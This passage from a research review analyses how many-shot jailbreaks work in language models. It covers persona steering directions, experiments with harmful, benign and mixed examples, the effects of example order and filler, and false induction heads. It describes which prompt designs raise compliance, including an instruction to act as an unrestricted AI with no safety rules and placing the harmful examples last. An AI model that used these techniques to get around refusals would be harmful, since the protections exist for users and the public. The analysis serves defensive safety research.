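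The team's comparison of activations suggests that examples in a prompt may have more in common with a written description than with steering. Activations under a system prompt and under a prompt with five example conversations had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 at the layers most important for safety. The similarity between prompting and steering was only 0.11 to 0.20, but the team used four times the usual steering strength in some of its activation analyses, which would have exaggerated the difference if it did so here. The example conversations were also harmless, and the prompts containing them also described the persona, which would have made the two kinds of prompt more alike.

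### Where steering acts and what it costs

Strong steering can make a model incoherent, which complicates measuring compliance. Garbled text raises the measured compliance rate if researchers count every answer that is not a refusal, and lowers it if they count only answers with usable harmful information. Steering can therefore seem to cause or prevent a jailbreak by damaging the model.

Izawa and colleagues found that standard benchmarks often miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, and had a judge model score the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where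 the written answers had become incoherent. A test of instruction following also missed the early loss of coherence. Benchmark scores are therefore limited evidence that activation capping does no damage, although the capped models in Lu and colleagues' conversations gave sensible advice.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was where the steering vector is added. Researchers normally add it to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream carries knowledge, grammar and everything else the model is using, so adding a vector there may amplify unrelated information. The team compared this with steering only the three Style Modulation Heads, the attention heads that contribute most to persona directions.

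The comparison uses the average trait score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the usual method reached 17.8 out of 100 and the three heads reached 60.7. For evil, the usual method reached 14.3, so there may be little room to make this model more evil before its answers deteriorate.

Steering the attention heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying traits related to safety, where steering the residual stream just after the heads worked better. Because the heads mainly control style, comparing compliance at the two sites could also show whether sounding like a villain is enough for a jailbreak. It would not be enough if steering the heads made a model sound like a villain but still refuse harmful requests.

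The team also told Qwen to show a trait, then zeroed the outputs of the heads that contributed most. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy remained stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect on trait scores. This is stronger evidence than steering because it shows that these heads were necessary for the system prompts to produce the trait. However, the experiment measured trait expression, not compliance with harmful requests.

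### Testing whether the examples use a direction

Steering can show that a direction can change compliance, but not that many-shot prompts work through it. To test whether the direction is necessary, researchers can remove it and check whether the examples still increase compliance.

The test has four conditions. Researchers measure compliance with and without the harmful examples, first with the direction intact and then with it removed. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

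| | Direction intact | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | 2% |
| Many harmful examples | 60% | 50% |

The examples raise compliance by 55 percentage points when the direction is intact and by 48 points when it is not. The share of their effect that disappears is

1 − (50 − 2) / (60 − 5) ≈ 13%

The conditions without examples are necessary because removing the direction also affects ordinary requests. Removing it lowers compliance by 10 points in the bottom row, but also by 3 points when the prompt contains no examples, which a comparison within the bottom row alone would miss.

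The 13% figure also depends on measuring compliance in percentage points. In log-odds, the scale of the Bayesian model, compliance rises by 3.35 with the direction intact (from −2.94 to 0.41) and by 3.89 with it removed (from −3.89 to 0). On that scale, the examples have a slightly larger effect when the direction is removed, so this result would be poor evidence that the examples work through it.

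The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose that removing the direction lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0.95 whatever the prompt contains, enough to reduce compliance without examples from 5% to 2%. Compliance with examples would fall from 60% to about 37%. By the formula, 37% of the examples' effect would have disappeared, even though that effect did not depend on the direction at all. A much larger fall, say from 60% to 4%, would be convincing evidence of dependence on either scale.

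With 100 separate requests in each condition, the standard error of the 7-point difference would be about 7.5 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 2.4. Using the same requests in all four conditions would probably reduce the standard error, because jailbreaks work more often on some requests than on others.

### Comparisons with other directions

Removing random directions shows how much of the reduction in the examples' effect comes from altering the activations at all. If removing a random direction leaves compliance at 5% without examples and 59% with them, about 2% of the examples' effect disappears, compared with 13% when the persona direction is removed. Repeating this with many random directions would show how unusual 13% is.

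Removing a random direction is a weak control because activations usually have such a small component along it that removing it changes almost nothing. A better comparison would remove directions that account for as much of the activation as the persona direction does, such as one for a harmless pirate persona or one for the format of the examples. It would also include the refusal direction, because the evil vector may overlap with it.

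### What to remove, and where

Removing a direction sets its projection to zero, which is not always a neutral value. In the toy example, the default assistant has a projection of 5 on the Assistant Axis and the demon has 1. Setting the projection to zero would make the model less assistant-like than the demon and might increase compliance. For the Assistant Axis, it would be better to fix the projection at the value it has when the harmful request appears without examples.

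The choice of tokens also affects what researchers can conclude from the test. Removing the direction from every token changes how the model processes the examples as well as how it replies, so either change could cause a drop in compliance. Removing it only where the reply begins leaves the examples intact, but later layers and tokens can rebuild the persona component from them. Running both versions of the test would help locate the effect.

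Even a well-run test that removes a persona direction could miss a real persona effect. The model might represent the character in several directions, or rely on another mechanism when one is removed. If the many-shot examples produce just as much compliance without the direction, it is not necessary for the jailbreak, but it may still contribute when present.

### Parts of the test that researchers have tried

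A brief literature search found no necessity test of a persona direction on many-shot prompts, though one may well exist. In the most similar experiment on many-shot prompts, Mishra and colleagues studied refusal rather than persona. They used a refusal vector to steer a model into answering harmful requests, then used those answers as the examples in many-shot prompts. The model still refused when the prompt had one example, but often complied when it had 32 to 64.

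The examples and steering produced different activations, so the team infers that the two attacks work through different mechanisms. But the comparison covers the whole activation, so both attacks could still reduce the refusal component by the same amount. Removing or restoring that component while the model processes the many-shot prompts would test the inference more directly.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) has a suitable design for this, although it too concerns refusal and uses role-play prompts. Its experiments change activations only at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. They test whether restoring the part of a refusal-related direction that role-play had weakened increases refusals of role-play prompts, and whether removing the direction decreases refusals of plain harmful prompts.

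For many-shot prompts, researchers could do the same with a persona direction. They would return the projection onto that direction to its value without the examples and see whether the model refused again. They would then take a harmful request with no examples, set its projection to the value the examples had produced, and see whether the model complied. The values need to match because a much larger push along the direction might produce compliance that the examples could not have caused through it.

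## What harmful, benign and mixed examples teach the model

Researchers can also change the examples in a prompt instead of editing the model's activations directly. Dai and Patel mixed harmful examples with benign ones, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request. The benign examples should strengthen the attack if the model is learning the broad rule "answer the question", but not if it is inferring that the assistant has a bad character.

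### Three hypotheses about mixed examples

Let N_h be the number of harmful examples in a prompt and N_b the number of benign ones. Dai and Patel considered three ways in which compliance with a final harmful request might depend on them:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, only N_h + N_b matters, because every example shows the assistant complying.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only N_h matters. The model already answers harmless requests, so seeing more of them teaches it nothing.
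- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, but not equally. Benign examples could raise compliance ("amplification") or lower it ("dilution").

The models were given 4 to 128 examples as earlier turns in a chat, normally with the benign ones first. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote the example answers. Each of the 1,404 harmful requests was tested twice, with different examples, and a classifier counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance. Without examples, the compliance rate was 10.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7% in OLMo-3.1-32B, 22.4% in Gemma-4-31B and 33.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

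To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers fixed the total number of examples and varied the harmful share from 0 to 100%. If the hypothesis were right, compliance would have stayed flat, but in Llama, OLMo and Gemma it varied significantly at every total. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less certain. Its compliance stayed low throughout, and although the differences were significant at four of the six totals, they disappeared when the researchers used another set of benign examples.

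The other set consisted of harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. For example, a request for instructions to build a bomb became one for instructions to build a computer. Llama, OLMo and Gemma still distinguished the rewrites from the originals, as well as harmful requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The models seem to respond to whether a request is harmful, not just to its topic, length or wording.

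### How much benign examples change compliance

To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

A negative β₂ means dilution, a positive one means amplification, and zero means that benign examples have no effect. In Llama, β₂ was −0.178. Going from no benign examples to 31 raises N_b + 1 from 1 to 32, which changes the log-odds of compliance by −0.178 × ln 32, or −0.62. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.62), or about 0.54, so a compliance rate of 50% would fall to 35%.

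| Model | β₂ | Odds after 31 benign examples, relative to none | A 50% compliance rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 | 53% |

The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is tiny because the model rarely complies. It would raise a compliance rate of 10.3% to about 11.4%. The regression used about 42,000 answers per model, enough for very small effects to reach statistical significance.

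The dilution is much larger in Llama and Gemma, and distance doesn't explain it. The benign examples came before the harmful ones, so adding more of them left the harmful ones just as close to the final request. Adding them did make the prompt longer, so the dilution also shows that length alone doesn't weaken refusals in this set-up.

### A restored character or a weaker rule?

Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples reinforce the persona of a "helpful and harmless assistant" in Llama and Gemma. They did not measure activations, so this is an interpretation of the models' answers.

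In Bayesian terms, benign examples shouldn't change the odds between the ordinary assistant and an over-obliging one, because both would answer a harmless question. A malicious character would be slightly less likely to give a long series of polite, accurate answers. If each benign example were 98% as likely from this character as from the ordinary assistant, 31 of them would multiply the odds of the malicious character by 0.98³¹, or about 0.53, which is close to the fitted value for Llama. Dilution therefore fits a malicious character better, while OLMo's result fits an over-obliging one.

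The task explanation can account for dilution without invoking a character. Suppose the model compresses the examples into a single summary, as in the task-vector experiments, and that summary is a plain average. Eight harmful examples on their own would determine the whole summary, but adding 24 benign examples would reduce their weight to a quarter. The evidence for the rule "answer harmful questions" would then be weaker, because the prompt also shows a more ordinary pattern. If only the harmful share mattered, β₁ and β₂ would be equal and opposite, but the paper reports only β₂.

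One result from Llama is harder for this averaging account to explain. With 16 harmful and 48 benign examples in random order, Llama complied 15.8% of the time, less than half its rate without any examples. Weakening the evidence for a harmful rule could lower compliance to the no-example rate, but not below it. The benign examples must have had a further effect. A stronger ordinary-assistant character is a reasonable explanation, but so is a learned rule to behave like a normal chatbot, and the two would be hard to tell apart. Gemma's results don't require either explanation. With the same mix and the harmful examples anywhere but last, Gemma complied 22% to 32% of the time, at or above its no-example rate.

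*Persona Non Grata* also tested benign examples alone, in a control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues put five neutral conversations before each harmful request and described no persona. The model gave unsafe answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% without the conversations. They conclude that benign examples independently make the model safer.

The difference is in the direction expected from dilution, but the evidence is weak. The 2.8% comes from 30,000 answers to only about 380 harmful prompts, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference. The control also may not have been free of personas. The team ran it once for each of its 25 personas, supposedly with the persona removed. Neutral conversations should have given similar rates under every label, but the rate was 9.1% in the runs labelled with low conscientiousness and 0.6% in those labelled with high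 agreeableness.

Activation measurements could help explain why benign examples dilute the attack. If benign examples restore the ordinary character, they should move the model's activations back towards the default end of the Assistant Axis. Researchers could also have the assistant in the benign examples answer as a harmless pirate. The pirate's answers should dilute the attack less if the ordinary assistant's character causes the dilution, and about as much if only the harmful share of the examples matters.

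### The effect of preference training

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check at which stage the effect of benign examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 benign examples would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.38, raising a 50% compliance rate to 58%. β₂ was −0.011 after direct preference optimization and −0.012 in the final model, and neither value differs significantly from zero.

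At the earlier stage, benign examples seem to have taught the model something like the broad rule "answer the question". After preference training, only the harmful examples had a measurable effect. The persona explanation could also explain this change, because preference training may make an over-obliging character harder to bring out, so that examples of ordinary helpfulness are no longer enough. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the same training stage weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors in a smaller OLMo model. The two studies used different models and measurements, so the match in timing is only suggestive.

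Preference training removed amplification from OLMo but did not produce dilution, so something else must explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma. Differences in their safety data could be the cause, but experiments on finished models can't show whether they are.

### Order matters

Dai and Patel also arranged 32 harmful and 32 benign examples in five different orders. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last instead of first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. Order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

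The effect was especially clear when few examples were harmful. With 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if the harmful ones came last. With 48 harmful and 16 benign examples, Gemma complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%), probably because some harmful examples were near the end either way.

A Bayesian reader who treated the examples as independent evidence would reach the same conclusion whatever their order. Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't account for order either, because it includes the number of examples but not their positions. A better formula would give recent examples more weight, whether the hypothesis is a persona or a rule.

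We would expect a recency effect if the model mainly imitates the answers it has just seen, but the effect is also compatible with a change of character. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message strongly predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis, so a model's character may be about as sensitive to recent text as a rule the model follows.

Compliance was nearly the same whether the harmful examples came first, with 32 benign ones after them, or in the middle, with only 16 after them. A run of 16 benign examples at the end therefore seems to provide most of the protection. SafeEnd, the defence that adds a single refusal after the harmful request, also depends heavily on position.

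### Copying a format without complying

Many-shot prompts teach a format as well as a behaviour. To separate the two, Dai and Patel began every answer in the examples with the same words, either "Answer:" or a sentence offering to help. They then counted how often the model copied these words and checked whether it complied.

Llama copied the format even when it refused. After equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, 86.9% of its refusals began with "Answer:" in the first version of the test, and 51.5% began with the offer to help in the second. As the harmful share of the examples rose from 25% to 75%, the rate at which Llama copied "Answer:" stayed between 86% and 92%. Its compliance rate, measured without the added words, rose from 10.5 percentage points below the rate without examples to 17 points above it.

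Learning the format is not enough to make Llama comply. This is evidence against the simplest task explanation, in which the model just continues the surface pattern of the answers, but not against one in which it learns a rule about content, such as "give the requested information". A refusal that opens with an offer to help also doesn't suggest that the model has adopted a consistent new character.

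Gemma, by contrast, copied the offer to help in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel think that a refusal, once triggered, overrides everything Gemma has picked up from the examples. Another possibility is that Gemma's refusals follow a fixed form that leaves no room for the offer.

Adding the offer to help to the examples also had opposite effects on compliance, raising it by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Perhaps Gemma's training taught it to treat such phrases as a sign of a jailbreak. Since the same change can strengthen an attack on one model and weaken it on another, findings about format in Llama may not apply to other models.

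### False induction heads

Older research identified parts of a model that help it copy bad examples. One such part is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads also play a major role in in-context learning beyond literal copying.

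Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how language models respond to incorrect examples. They gave each model up to 40 labelled texts and asked for the label of a new one. In some prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, for instance by marking all positive reviews negative. They then read off the answer each model would have given at each layer.

In the early layers, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy. Accuracy then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for most datasets. With false examples, GPT-J's final answers were right 37.4% of the time. Switching off its late attention heads raised this to 47.6%, while switching off the MLPs in the same layers raised it only to 38.0%. The late heads were therefore replacing some correct answers with false ones.

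The researchers looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. They scored each head by its attention to those labels minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. With three classes, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to same-class labels and 0.2 to the other two classes' labels combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. The highest-scoring heads also made the false labels more likely, so the researchers called them false induction heads.

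Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J closed 38.9% of the gap between its accuracy with correct examples and with false ones, averaged over 14 datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads were chosen using a separate toy dataset, which makes the result more convincing. Since most of the gap remained, copying by these heads was only part of the cause.

Mixed examples also had a smaller effect in this setting. Compared with correct examples, 40 false ones lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a prompt with half the labels correct lowered it by 12. So the effect can be weaker when correct examples are present, even with no villain involved. But the mixed prompt also contained fewer false examples, so this comparison can't show whether the correct ones themselves weakened the effect.

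The comparison with jailbreaks has limits. Halawi and colleagues tested short labels that a model can copy directly, and the task gave the model no reason to refuse. A many-shot prompt doesn't contain the answer to its final request, so induction heads could supply an opening phrase or a layout but not the harmful information. Llama tends to copy the offer to help and then refuse, which suggests that an opening phrase often isn't enough to prevent a refusal.

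Copying and task learning may also be hard to separate by removing heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads as distinct from function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, but finds that the two are correlated, so removing one kind could disturb the other. For many-shot jailbreaks, researchers could separately remove induction heads, function vector heads and the Style Modulation Heads that Izawa and colleagues linked to personas, then compare how much each removal weakens the effect of the harmful examples.

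### Harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for benign examples. In their tests, harmless or nonsense examples often helped an attack more than harmful ones did. They put up to 512 question-and-answer pairs, about 128,000 tokens, before each of 50 harmful requests that models had refused without examples. The pairs were all harmful, all harmless, half of each, or mock-Latin placeholder text. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

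| Pairs in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: 8 pairs | 512 pairs | Llama-3.1-70B: 8 pairs | 512 pairs | Qwen2.5-7B: 8 pairs | 512 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0% | 0% | 4% | 85% | 9% | 87% |
| Half of each | 16% | 0% | 29% | 68% | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless | 22% | 2% | 90% | 33% | 8% | 71% |
| Mock Latin | 40% | 4% | 61% | 76% | 18% | 10% |

Without any pairs, the rates were about 2%, 3% and 10% for the three models. Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than content, but the effect of length was not steady. With harmless pairs, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B was 90% at 8 pairs, zero at 256 and 33% at 512. Content also mattered at a fixed length. When the team filled the whole context with continuous text, the same model gave harmful answers 15% of the time after essays and 95% after mock Latin.

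These figures come from only 50 requests, so each request accounts for 2 percentage points. The team repeated the tests with the examples in shuffled order, which shows how much the order matters but not how the results would change with other requests.

The topic of the harmful examples made little consistent difference in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although varied topics made the attack more effective in Anil and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples might explain the difference, because they used public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new examples. If so, the advantage of varied topics may depend on how novel the examples are, which makes it poor evidence that the model adopts a character with no limits.

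Every prompt in the table began with an instruction to act as an unrestricted AI whose safety rules no longer applied. The mock-Latin prompts therefore contained a role and a rule, although their examples did not, so the results may conflict less with the persona and task explanations than they seem to. The instruction alone rarely worked, so the filler still had an effect.

For prompts with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, the team reported results only for harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers at any number of examples from 1 to 512. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers at most 6% of the time with up to 256 examples, but 78% of the time with 512. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 10% with 256 examples to 92% with 512. We would expect such sudden jumps near the limit of the context window if refusals break down in very long prompts.

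### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but benign examples weakened the attack in one and strengthened it in the other. The two teams added benign examples to different attacks. In Dai and Patel's prompts, the harmful examples are the attack, and the benign ones provide opposing evidence. In Kim and colleagues' prompts, the opening instruction is itself a jailbreak. The benign pairs after it show an assistant continuing the conversation under that instruction, which could make it seem more accepted.

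The choice of requests may explain part of the disagreement. Llama already complied with a third of Dai and Patel's requests, so benign examples could lower the rate noticeably. Kim and colleagues excluded requests that models answered at the start, and benign examples could hardly lower the remaining rate of about 2% by a visible amount. Prompt length is a less likely cause, because harmless pairs strengthened Kim and colleagues' attack on Llama at just 8 pairs, or about 2,000 tokens.

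Safety training may explain why harmful examples were so ineffective in Kim and colleagues' tests. They note that Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot jailbreaks. Openly harmful examples might trigger that defence, while harmless pairs and mock Latin do not. Consistent with this, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable after harmful pairs than after harmless ones, while the chatbot version was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Harmful examples still raised the probability of a harmful answer in the chatbot, even though the attack almost never succeeded. But this is limited evidence of the examples' influence, because that probability tends to rise with longer prompts in general.

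A direct test would use the same requests with and without the jailbreak instruction, and with and without benign pairs. If the instruction explains the disagreement, benign pairs should raise compliance when the instruction is present and lower it when the instruction is absent. The test could also include the kinds of filler used in *When Refusals Fail* (2025): random tokens, unrelated text, text related to the task, and a mixture of other tasks. The paper notes that related text can itself encourage refusals, for example when it contains information about fraud. Comparing benign conversations with these kinds of filler would show whether dilution requires an assistant behaving normally or works with any harmless text.
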